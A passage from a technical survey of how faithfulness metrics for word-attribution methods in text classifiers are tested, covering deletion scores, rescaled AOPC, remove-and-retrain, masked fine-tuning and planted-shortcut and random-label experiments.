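Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness gives $p(r) - p(x \setminus r)$, which cannot exceed 1. The wrapper scored 0.74 to 0.82 on movie reviews and 0.75 to 1.00 on BoolQ, falling short of 1 mainly because the detector sometimes misidentified an input.

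Hsia and colleagues also gamed EVAL-X, a measure designed to avoid out-of-distribution inputs. EVAL-X checks whether a separate model, trained on randomly masked texts, can recover the label from the highlighted words. The researchers highlighted the words in each review that were most typical of the predicted class in the training data. With 100 words highlighted, the separate model's accuracy was 92.4%, almost the same as the original classifier's 92.5%. These highlights use nothing from the classifier except its final prediction, so they can't show how it reached that prediction.

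Such a wrapper shows that two classifiers can agree on every text users submit and still get very different deletion scores, though no honest developer would build one. The falling scores that Hase and colleagues reported suggest that ordinary differences in training can have a similar but milder effect.

### Scores that different models can reach

Even without tricks or strange responses to gaps, the best possible score differs from one model to another. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with small artificial models. One is the four-word classifier from the start of this section, with contributions of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and another has contributions of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The correct attributions are known exactly for both models, but their comprehensiveness score is 0.75 in the first and 0.90 in the second, only because the second model relies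 more heavily on fewer words.

Interactions between words also change the range of possible comprehensiveness scores. Suppose a classifier gives 0.7 points if a review contains "superb" or "wonderful" or both, and 0.3 points if it contains "funny" or "clever" or both. For a review with all four words, comprehensiveness ranges from 0.325 to 0.6, depending on the ranking. If the classifier instead requires both words of a pair to give that pair's points, the range is 0.65 to 0.925, so even the worst ranking for this classifier scores higher than the best ranking for the first.

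When words are redundant, no ranking can be best on both measures. A ranking gets the highest comprehensiveness by putting "superb" and "wonderful" first, because the output drops by 0.7 points only when both are removed. It gets the best sufficiency by putting one word of each pair at the top, because "superb" and "funny" are enough for the full output. The ranking with the best possible comprehensiveness, 0.6, has a sufficiency of 0.4, while any ranking with the best possible sufficiency, 0.325, has a comprehensiveness of at most 0.425.

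The highest attainable score also differs between trained models. Edin and colleagues tried every possible order of removing words from Yelp reviews of up to 12 words. The highest attainable score was around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp and around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

Their remedy is to rescale each score by the range for that model and text:

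$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest possible AOPC}}{\text{highest possible AOPC} - \text{lowest possible AOPC}}.$$

Finding the exact limits requires checking every order, and a 12-word text has 479 million. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use a beam search, which builds the order word by word and keeps only the most promising partial orders. Keeping five was enough for most of their datasets, but news articles required 1,000. When it kept five, the search took about ten minutes for a 512-token text on a powerful graphics processor.

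They applied this to twelve models, eight attribution methods and five datasets, and compared the rankings before and after rescaling. The table gives Kendall correlations, where 1 means that the order did not change at all:

| Dataset | Ranking of models, comprehensiveness | Ranking of models, sufficiency | Ranking of methods, comprehensiveness | Ranking of methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
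| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Scaling the scores largely preserved the ranking of methods within a model but often changed the ranking of models. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compare unscaled scores across models, including the one by Hase and colleagues. The drop in scores after training on damaged texts may therefore partly reflect a change in the attainable range. Hase and colleagues warned against interpreting the drop as a sign that the retrained models had worse explanations.

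### Which comparisons survive

Deletion tests still measure how removing words changes a classifier's output. If removing LIME's top ten words from a review lowers the classifier's confidence by 0.4, and removing the top ten from integrated gradients lowers it by 0.2, then removing LIME's words affects this classifier more. This holds even though people can't make sense of the damaged text, because the test compares effects on the model's behavior.

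A comparison of two methods holds for one classifier and one way of removing words, provided both methods are tested on the same texts and percentages. The wrapper of Hsia and colleagues doesn't invalidate this comparison if the classifier is fixed in advance and nobody trained it to recognize one method's highlights. The attainable range doesn't either, because it is the same for both methods. A random ranking is also a fair comparison and a useful minimum, which several methods in the table from Atanasova and colleagues failed to beat.

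Deletion scores can't be compared between classifiers without rescaling. A higher comprehensiveness score doesn't show that a new architecture or training procedure makes a model easier to explain. Rescaling corrects for differences in the range of scores, but not for differences in how models respond to missing words. Scores from different papers are rarely comparable either, because researchers remove words in different ways and average over different percentages of words removed.

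Even a sound comparison applies only to the kind of removal tested. A method that finds the best words to mask may not find the best words to cut out, and neither result shows what would happen if a writer replaced "superb" with "decent". A high score also doesn't mean that the classifier learned anything sensible. Deletion scores can be high even when the classifier's final layer is untrained, as a later section describes.

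### Testing the metrics themselves

One way to evaluate a faithfulness metric is to give it pairs of explanations, one known to be more faithful than the other, and measure how often it scores the more faithful one higher. Researchers call this proportion the metric's diagnosticity. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) developed a version called causal diagnosticity, which creates the pairs by editing a language model's stored knowledge.

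For example, they ask whether Rihanna is a singer. They make one copy of the model treat her as a researcher and another treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no", but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful only to the first copy, so a good metric should score it higher than "Rihanna is a lawyer" for that copy.

The study covers explanations written in sentences, including both explanations a model gives after its answer and step-by-step reasoning it writes beforehand. It does not cover scores for individual words, and the seven metrics it tests do not include comprehensiveness or sufficiency. Its results therefore do not provide direct evidence about deletion tests for text classifiers.

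None of the seven metrics was significantly better than chance (0.50) on all four tasks with both models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. One metric replaces the written reasoning with dots and measures how much the answer's score changes. On the fact-checking task, it ranked the right explanation higher in 82% of cases for Qwen but only 28% for Gemma. The most reliable metric, which paraphrases the reasoning, scored above 0.50 in all eight measurements, but significantly so in only five.

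Some of the lowest results are partly artifacts of the scoring. One metric got 0.000 everywhere, but it only labels explanations faithful or unfaithful, and a tie between two explanations counts as a failure. Four other metrics did far better with continuous scores than with yes-or-no scores. The edits to the models also did not always work. The edits for the analogy task succeeded less than half the time by Zaman and Srivastava's own check, which assumes that a model should assign a higher probability to its faithful explanation.

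In 2022, Chan and colleagues introduced diagnosticity for word-level attributions, which measures how often a faithfulness metric rates real attributions above random scores. A metric can pass this easy test and still fail to identify which of two serious attribution methods is more faithful.

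## Retraining and masked training: making deletion a fair test

A deletion test gives a classifier texts with gaps in them, and some of the fall in its confidence may come from an erratic response to the gaps. One remedy is to train a new classifier on texts with the same gaps, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced this procedure for image classifiers and called it ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted it to text. It has four steps:

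1. Train a classifier and score every token in the training and test texts.
2. Replace the top-scoring 10% of tokens in each text with mask tokens.
3. Train a new classifier on the masked training texts and measure its accuracy on the masked test texts.
4. Repeat with the top 20%, 30% and so on up to 90%, and do the same with randomly chosen tokens.

If the attribution method found important words, accuracy should fall further than it does with random masking. Because accuracy varies by chance between training runs, Hooker and colleagues trained five models for each method and level of removal. With nine levels, testing one method on one dataset requires 45 new classifiers.

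### Recomputing the scores after each round

Redundant words make a negative result hard to interpret. Madsen and colleagues use the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." Suppose the original classifier relies only on "great". A faithful method ranks "great" first and gives "liked" a low score. But once "great" is removed, the retrained classifier can use "liked" instead, so accuracy stays high. It would also stay high if the method had wrongly highlighted "the" and "movie". So when a method does no better than random masking, ROAR can't distinguish a bad method from a dataset with redundant words.

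Madsen and colleagues propose Recursive ROAR, which recomputes the scores after each round. It masks the top 10% of tokens, retrains the classifier, scores the remaining tokens with the new classifier, and masks another 10%. In the example, the second classifier relies on "liked", so a faithful method now ranks that word first and the next round removes it. Madsen and colleagues tested the procedure on an artificial problem with 16 input numbers, four of which were informative and interchangeable. With a linear model's weights as the scores, Recursive ROAR gave the same curve as removing the four informative numbers first, while ordinary ROAR did worse.

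Masking 10% of tokens at a time is a compromise. Retraining after every single token would take too much computation for whole texts, but redundant words can remain unmasked within a 10% round. On one question-answering task, masking the top 10% by gradient (about 30 tokens) lowered accuracy to 65%, while masking only ten tokens, one per round, lowered it to 30%.

### Which methods beat random masking

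Madsen and colleagues tested an LSTM with an attention layer and RoBERTa on eight datasets. Two contain movie reviews, two contain hospital records (one for diagnosing diabetes, one for telling chronic from acute anemia), and SNLI contains sentence pairs. The other three come from bAbI, a set of artificial stories with questions that require information from one, two or three sentences of the story. The attribution methods were gradient saliency, gradient times input, integrated gradients and, for the LSTM only, attention weights. They left out SHAP because they considered it too slow to compute for every text in every round.

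They summarized each curve with a relative score:

$$\text{relative score} = \frac{\text{area between the random curve and the method's curve}}{\text{area between the random curve and the fully masked result}}.$$

A score of 0% means the method did no better than random masking, and 100% means accuracy fell immediately to its level with every token masked. That level can be above chance. For the sentence pairs, they masked only one of the two sentences, and RoBERTa still got 71% right from the other.

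These are the scores for RoBERTa, averaged over five training runs:

| Dataset | Gradient saliency | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie-review sentences (SST) | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| Full movie reviews (IMDB) | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| Anemia | 18.2 | 8.8 | 12.5 |
| Diabetes | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |
| bAbI, one sentence | 64.2 | 52.1 | 48.2 |
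| bAbI, two sentences | 57.8 | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| bAbI, three sentences | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

Gradient saliency beat random masking on all eight datasets, based on the 95% confidence intervals. Gradient times input did not on anemia, and integrated gradients did worse than random masking on the hardest bAbI task. Integrated gradients did best on the reviews and sentence pairs, and gradient saliency did best on the rest, although the intervals for anemia overlap heavily. Because integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation, Madsen and colleagues concluded that it was rarely worth using.

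The results also depended on the model. On the sentence pairs, integrated gradients scored −13.9 for the LSTM and 56.7 for RoBERTa. Plain gradients were no better than random for the LSTM on IMDB. Attention weights beat random masking on all eight datasets, though only barely on anemia. Recomputing the scores mattered most for diabetes, where the records are long and repetitive. On that dataset, gradient saliency and gradient times input beat random masking only with recomputed scores.

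A negative score may not mean that a method picked irrelevant words, because the masking itself can leak the correct label. The methods explain the correct label, so they may mask "bad" in negative reviews and leave it in positive ones. A retrained classifier can then learn that "bad" indicates a positive review. Madsen and colleagues saw accuracy rise slightly with more masking in the bAbI task where integrated gradients scored −27.9. They argue that this leak can make a method look worse than it is, but not better.

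*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports another distortion, a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR scores, and recommends more caution in using them as a benchmark. Blurriness mainly concerns images and has no obvious counterpart in a ranking of words.

### The retrained model is a different model

A more basic objection to ROAR is that it never tests the classifier someone wants to explain. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on image classifiers, observes that ROAR measures a series of retrained models, and so indicates how well a method finds the key features of a dataset. Madsen and colleagues accept this and say their results describe an architecture, not any single trained model.

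This matters whenever a classifier ignores useful information in its training data. For example, a method could highlight every word strongly associated with either label without ever examining the classifier. Masking those words would deprive any new classifier of its best clues, so the method could still score well on ROAR. But its highlights would be wrong for a classifier that had learned to rely on message headers. Ordinary deletion tests don't have this weakness because they test the original classifier.

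### Training once with random masks

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) avoid both problems by including masked text in fine-tuning, the stage that turns a general language model into a classifier. Half of the texts in each batch stay whole. For each of the others, the program masks a randomly chosen share of the tokens, from 0 to 100%. This range is wider than the one Hase and colleagues used in training, because the test itself goes from no masking to full masking.

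The test then follows Recursive ROAR without the retraining. It masks the top 10% of tokens, recomputes the scores with the same classifier, masks another 10%, and continues until every token is masked. Skipping the retraining means that the classifier tested is the one that will be used, and that no new classifier can learn from a leaked label.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar tested masked training on 16 datasets with two sizes of RoBERTa. Average accuracy on unmasked texts did not fall. However, training took roughly twice as many passes through the data, and some runs of the larger model failed on two bAbI tasks. On fully masked texts, normally trained classifiers were less accurate than always guessing the most common class, while those trained with masks were about as accurate as that guess.

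They also compared the classifier's internal activations on the test's masked texts with its activations on randomly masked validation texts, because an attribution method doesn't choose which words to mask at random. For classifiers trained with masks, they found no significant difference in nearly all cases. This doesn't prove that the test's masked texts are familiar to the classifier, since the comparison could miss a difference.

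The table gives relative scores for the smaller RoBERTa model. "Signed" scores distinguish words that support the label from words that count against it, while "absolute" scores drop the sign.

| Method | SST-2 | SNLI | IMDB | bAbI, two sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency (L2 norm) | 40.4 | 62.2 | 47.8 | 96.3 |
| Gradient times input, absolute | 23.5 | 44.8 | 24.7 | 92.0 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 45.3 | 62.3 | 35.4 | 98.3 |
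| Leave-one-out, absolute | 54.9 | 73.6 | 39.8 | 96.3 |
| Gradient times input, signed | −12.2 | 9.2 | −6.2 | 65.7 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 105.6 | 113.5 | 77.3 | 136.3 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 171.3 | 186.6 | 130.7 | 136.0 |
| Beam search | 187.3 | 205.2 | not run | 139.2 |

A score can exceed 100%, which is meant to represent perfect faithfulness, and reach 171% because of how the scale is defined. The scale assumes that masking can't lower accuracy below what the classifier gets on fully masked text, which is about 50% on SST-2. But masking only the words that support the correct label can lower it further. If a positive review reads "thin plot, superb acting", masking "superb" leaves "thin", and the classifier confidently gives the wrong answer.

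The unscaled results for SST-2 show how this happens. Averaged over all levels of masking, random masking kept accuracy about 30 points above the fully masked level. Signed leave-one-out pushed accuracy 52 points below the random curve, which is about 171% of that gap when calculated from the unrounded figures. Masking words by absolute score can't selectively push the model toward the wrong answer in this way, because it mixes words that support the label with words that oppose it. Signed methods are therefore best compared with each other.

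Among the signed methods, leave-one-out clearly beat integrated gradients on three of the four datasets in the table and tied on the fourth. Without signs, the results are less clear, and on IMDB plain gradients had a higher average than leave-one-out. The test also favors leave-one-out, since leave-one-out, like the test, masks words and measures the effect. Recomputing the scores helps leave-one-out further, because a redundant word that scores zero at first gets a high score once its duplicate is removed.

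Beam search has an even greater advantage because it searches directly for the most damaging masking order, so its high score, like those of Hase and colleagues' search methods, isn't independent evidence of faithfulness. It was too slow for long texts such as full movie reviews. It also doesn't always find the best order. On BoolQ, it scored 261%, while signed leave-one-out scored 323%.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar also argue that masked training makes the attributions themselves more faithful. This is plausible for leave-one-out, which now measures the model's response to familiar inputs, but the direct evidence is weak. On SST-2, gradient saliency scored 40.4 in their test and 26.1 under Recursive ROAR, but the two tests used different models. They don't compare these results with normally trained classifiers because their test isn't valid for them.

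### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, extend this approach from fine-tuning to the initial training of a language model. They call an attribution faithful, for a chosen set of interventions such as masking a token, if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict what each intervention does to the output, within a stated tolerance.
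- **Validity:** the model's training included the kind of altered input that the intervention produces.

If $\Delta f$ is the measured change in the logit and $\widehat{\Delta f}$ is the change that the scores imply, agreement requires

$$|\Delta f - \widehat{\Delta f}| \le \xi,$$

where $\xi$ is the tolerance. Gradients can fail on agreement, and leave-one-out with an unfamiliar mask token fails on validity.

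Whether an attribution meets the agreement condition depends on the interventions chosen. For the two redundant words of praise, leave-one-out gives each word a score of 0, which matches the effect of removing either word alone, while integrated gradients gives each 0.5, which matches only the effect of removing both. If the scores are added to predict the effect of removing both words, no pair of scores can exactly match all three removals.

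To meet these conditions, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. It learns by reconstructing texts in which a random share of the tokens is masked, so the mask token comes to represent missing information. The model also passes its predictions through a layer of concepts, many of which have human-readable labels. Each output logit is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder, so changing one of those contributions changes the logit by the same amount.

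The case for its word scores is weaker. The paper defines a word's importance as the change in the logit when a mask replaces the word, but computes it using integrated gradients with the mask token as the baseline. The two can differ, as the words of praise show. The paper says the path from mask to word passes through states the model was trained on, but training includes only the two ends of the path, not the blended embeddings between them. The paper's four interpretability metrics all concern the concepts, so none checks whether the word scores predict the effect of masking.

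Building such a model takes a lot of resources. Steerling-8B required 1.35 trillion tokens of training text and a system for labeling that text with more than 33,000 concepts. After instruction tuning, it averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 27.9% for LLaMA2 7B and 55.4% for LLaMA3 8B. The rival models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, so these scores don't show how much interpretability reduces performance. In controlled comparisons, adding the concept layer had only a small effect on how performance improved with scale.

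Masked fine-tuning takes far less compute, but developers have to do it before the classifier goes into use. Fine-tuning an existing classifier changes its weights, so the new version may rely on different words. The owner could switch to the new version and explain its future predictions, but this wouldn't explain why the old one flagged a comment last month. An outsider who can only submit texts can't retrain the classifier at all.

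## Planted clues: tests in which the right answer is known

Researchers can use deletion tests and retraining to compare attribution methods with each other or with random scores, but nobody knows the correct ranking of words for an ordinary trained classifier. To create a case with a known answer, researchers plant a clue by adding an artificial token to some of the training texts and letting it determine the label. If the classifier learns this rule, an accurate method should rank the token first.

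Bastings and colleagues turned the idea into a protocol with six steps:

1. Choose a kind of shortcut, such as one artificial token for each label.
2. Copy some texts from an ordinary dataset, insert the artificial tokens at random positions, and label each copy by the rule, whatever the text says. Add the copies to the training data, which grows by 20%. Also build a test set that consists only of such texts.
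3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and a second one, of the same design, on the original data.
4. Check that the first classifier relies on the artificial tokens.
5. Rank the tokens in the synthetic test texts with each attribution method.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the planted tokens.

Step 4 compares the accuracy of the two classifiers on the synthetic test set. The classifier trained on the mixed data should get nearly 100%, which shows that it learned the rule. The other should get about 50%, which shows that the ordinary words in these texts don't predict the label. Every BERT and LSTM classifier trained with the tokens got at least 99.7%, and those trained without them got 50%. Learning the rule lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 points, averaged over the shortcuts.

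### Three kinds of shortcut

Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of shortcut in separate copies of the data:

| Shortcut | Rule |
|---|---|
| Single token | "#0" means label 0, and "#1" means label 1 |
| Token in context | The same, but only if a third artificial token is also in the text |
| Ordered pair | Both "#0" and "#1" are in the text, and whichever comes first gives the label |

The two-token rules imitate shortcuts that classifiers learn from real data. When a review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", BERT models trained on IMDB largely ignore the rest of the review. The "3" is informative only with the other words, and the order of the words matters. To stop the classifier from relying on just one token of a pair, Bastings and colleagues also inserted single artificial tokens into ordinary training texts without changing the labels.

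The accuracy check can't confirm that this worked for the token in context. Every text in that synthetic test set contains the context token, so a classifier that ignored it and used only "#0" or "#1" would also get 100%. The scattered tokens make it more likely that the classifier uses both, but a test on texts with only one of the two would have shown whether it does.

The main measure is precision. If a text contains $k$ planted tokens, precision is the share of them that the method puts in its top $k$ places:

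$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{|\text{top}_k(x) \cap \text{planted}(x)|}{k},$$

where $D$ is the synthetic test set. A second measure, mean rank, is how far down the ranking one has to read, on average, to find all the planted tokens. If a method ranks one token of a pair first and the other twelfth, its precision for that text is 0.5 and its rank is 12.

### BERT and the LSTM give opposite rankings

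There were nine classifiers of each type, one for each combination of three datasets and three shortcuts. The datasets were SST-2 (about 20 tokens per text), IMDB (texts about ten times as long), and Wikipedia comments labeled as toxic or not. Each cell in the table gives the lowest and highest precision across the three datasets. Integrated gradients used mask tokens as the baseline for BERT and zero embeddings for the LSTM. LIME used 3,000 samples.

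| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, pair | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.41–0.44 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.23–0.48 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.80–0.95 |
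| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

With BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient found almost every planted token. Averaging the gradient's entries instead gave poor results, probably because large positive and negative entries cancel. Gradient times input did little better than the mean. LIME matched the gradient norm for single tokens but not for pairs.

With the LSTM, the gradient norm was one of the worst methods for two-token shortcuts, and gradient times input had a perfect score on single-token shortcuts. A method's success on the simplest shortcut also did not reliably predict its success on the others. On IMDB, gradient times input scored 1.00 for a single token but only 0.35 for a token in context.

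Precision alone can understate or overstate how easily a developer would find the planted tokens. On the toxicity data, the LSTM's gradient norm ranked the single planted token first in only 37% of texts, but the token's average rank was 2, so a developer reading the top few words would usually find it. For BERT on IMDB with a token in context, LIME's precision was 0.77, but a developer would have to read down to rank 97 on average to find both tokens, because LIME often ranked one near the top and the other far down.

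These results come from a single training run per classifier, so small differences may be due to chance. The large ones are unlikely to be, since the gradient norm beat gradient times input by at least 0.40 on all nine BERT classifiers.

The results also conflict with some retraining tests. For RoBERTa, Madsen and colleagues found that integrated gradients did better than plain gradients on movie reviews and sentence pairs. A method can be better on one kind of test and worse on the other because their test measures whether it finds all the words that a retrained model could use, while a planted-clue test measures whether it finds the one or two tokens that determine the label.

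### Baselines, mask tokens and sample sizes

Integrated gradients and LIME have settings that users often leave at their defaults. These are the BERT results for the single-token shortcut:

| Method and setting | SST-2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
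| The same, explaining the probability | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| LIME, 100 samples | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| LIME, 1,000 samples | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

No baseline for integrated gradients was best on all three datasets, although mask tokens usually did well. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 rarely made a difference. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients had the same precision as gradient times input on all nine BERT classifiers, so averaging gradients along the path did not improve precision. LayerNorm could be the reason, because it largely cancels changes of scale. The gradients may therefore point in much the same direction all along a path that only shrinks the embeddings.

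Explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered the precision of integrated gradients but made little difference to the other gradient methods. The sigmoid scales all the gradients at any one input by the same factor, but that factor varies along the path used by integrated gradients, so some parts of the path count for much more than others.

LIME's results depended on how it removed words. For BERT on SST-2 with a token in context, precision was 0.88 when LIME replaced words with the "unknown" token, 0.62 when it used the mask token, and 0.63 when it deleted the words. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the unknown token works better because it appears during fine-tuning, while the mask token appears only in BERT's original training. Hase and colleagues objected to deletion tests on similar grounds.

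### Do residual connections explain the reversal?

Bastings and colleagues guess that gradients work better for BERT because its residual connections (also called skip connections) make the gradients less noisy. The mathematics of shattered gradients makes this plausible, since residual connections keep the gradients at different inputs from becoming unrelated.

The pattern of errors on the LSTM fits the guess less well. If noise were the only problem, it should also hide single tokens, but the gradient norm found 95% of them on SST-2 and all of them on IMDB. With two tokens, its precision was close to 0.50 on every dataset, which is what we would see if it usually found one and missed the other. Saturation could cause this if one token pushed the network into a range where small changes to the other had little effect. Training LSTMs with and without residual connections would test the guess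 directly, but Bastings and colleagues compared only two designs, which differ in many other ways.

### How planted clues differ from real evidence

A method that reliably finds planted tokens may still misjudge how much each word contributes in an ordinary review. Planted tokens don't occur in the original data, so the classifier learns what they mean only from the rule. They are also decisive because the label always follows the rule, whereas even "superb" appears in some negative reviews. In an ordinary review, the evidence is spread over many weaker words that repeat, strengthen or reverse one another.

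The clues are also lexical, meaning that they consist of particular words. Bastings and colleagues chose lexical clues because highlights can only mark words. But classifiers also learn shortcuts that don't depend on particular words, such as how many words two sentences share. Tests with lexical clues can't show how an attribution method behaves when the classifier relies on such a shortcut.

Even for lexical clues, the protocol establishes which tokens matter but not how high each should score. The gradient norm passes the test on BERT even though it doesn't show which label a token supports. The test also doesn't check whether a score accurately estimates the effect of removing a word.

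Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, criticized earlier planted clues as extreme and used weaker ones. They replaced actors' names in IMDB reviews so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. The names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews. They trained GPT-2 to classify short extracts. Inserting the "bad" actor into positive reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%, and inserting the "good" actor into negative ones lowered it from 70% to 33%. The classifier therefore used the names, but also other words. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, they overrode almost everything else.

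To test attribution methods, Eshuijs and colleagues compared the scores each method gave the "bad" actor's name with those it gave random names in the same 1,000 reviews. LIME separated the two better than integrated gradients did. Their own method, which finds attention heads that push the output toward a label and traces their effect back to the tokens, did about as well as LIME, with a clearer gap between the scores. It needed one forward pass, while LIME needed 3,000. But they designed it after studying how this model handled these names, so the comparison favors it. They also warn that it could wrongly highlight a final period if the model had gathered information from the whole sentence at that token.

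The expected answers can also come from natural sentences. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* generates them with a grammar parser and finds that the quality of explanations differs between model families. This method avoids artificial tokens, but the parser makes some errors. It is also less certain that the model relies on the expected word, because a grammatical relation shows which word ought to matter, and a model can get the right answer in another way.

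### Texts with nothing to find

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, instead removed every clue. They generated sequences of 20 tokens and labeled them at random, so no token or position carried information about the label. One dataset mixed "table", "the" and periods, another mixed periods and commas, and the third put 20 different tokens, mostly punctuation marks, in random order. If neither the attribution method nor the classifier is biased, each position should rank first equally often.

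They fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of it, from ten random seeds each. As expected, the classifiers performed at chance level. Kamp and colleagues then applied six attribution methods to 1,000 test sequences and recorded which token each method ranked first. They compared the resulting distribution over positions with an even one, using the Jensen–Shannon distance:

$$\text{JS}(P, U) = \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(U\,\|\,M)}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(P + U).$$

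$P$ is the method's distribution, $U$ is the even one, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The distance is 0 if $P$ and $U$ are identical and at most 1. A method that ranked the first token highest in half of the texts, and chose evenly among the other positions in the other half, would have a distance of about 0.45.

These are the distances for position, with the results of all ten seeds combined:

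| Method | Words and periods, BERT | Words and periods, ModernBERT | Periods and commas, BERT | Periods and commas, ModernBERT | Different marks, BERT | Different marks, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients, not multiplied by the input | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
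| Integrated gradients, multiplied by the input | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

Plain gradients had the strongest position preference in five of the six columns. For ModernBERT on periods and commas, they strongly favored the first token. The methods also preferred certain tokens to others, with distances averaging 0.05, 0.04 and 0.19 across methods for BERT on the three datasets, and 0.15, 0.06 and 0.29 for ModernBERT. On average, position preferences were thus weaker for ModernBERT than for BERT, but token preferences were stronger. A randomization test ruled out sampling noise in every case.

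These preferences for certain token positions don't prove that the attributions are wrong. A classifier that performs at chance may still respond more to some positions than to others because of its original training, random starting weights, or accidental patterns in the random labels. If its output is most sensitive to the first token, a gradient that ranks that token highest is correct.

Gradients and LIME measure different things, so both could accurately describe the same model and still favor different positions. Kamp and colleagues argue that if the model were the only source of bias, all the methods would show the same bias, but that would follow only if the methods measured the same thing. To show that a method is at fault, one would need evidence that its scores fail to predict the changes it is meant to measure.

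The deletion metrics could not settle this either. On the dataset of different marks, with only the top-ranked token counted as highlighted, comprehensiveness was between 0.00 and 0.01 for every method, and sufficiency was between −0.07 and 0.00. Removing the top-ranked token hardly affected the output, whichever method had picked it. Some token always gets the highest score, even when no token matters much, so a developer should check the size of the effect before interpreting a highlight.

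The follow-up experiment used natural text and two accurate classifiers, both with F1 scores above 0.98. The classifiers had to recognize causal statements, such as sentences with "because" or "as a result of". Kamp and colleagues joined three causal sentences into one text and used all six possible orders, so that each sentence appeared equally often in each position. They made negative examples in the same way from three sentences without causal statements.

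Position preferences were much weaker here. BERT's highlights fell slightly more often on the last sentence, especially in negative examples. For ModernBERT on positive examples, the distance from an even distribution was 0.01 for LIME and 0.11 for Partition SHAP. Changing the order of the sentences rules out their content as an explanation, but BERT may actually rely more on the last of three sufficient clues.

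Plain gradients were best at finding planted tokens in BERT, but they also had the strongest position bias when there was nothing to find. These results are compatible because a decisive token can produce a gradient large enough to outweigh this bias, while the bias may remain visible in a text with only weak evidence. Finding planted clues is therefore a poor guarantee that a method will be accurate on texts in which no word stands out.

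### Clues nobody is looking for

In a planted-clue test, the researchers know which token to look for, but a developer checking a new classifier usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the developer's situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, but they used image classifiers, so their results apply to text only by analogy.

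In one study, researchers planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of X-rays or dog photographs. They called a classifier "spurious" if adding the clue to images from other classes made it predict the class with the planted clue more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it did so less than 10% of the time. They then measured the visual similarity of attribution maps on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate.

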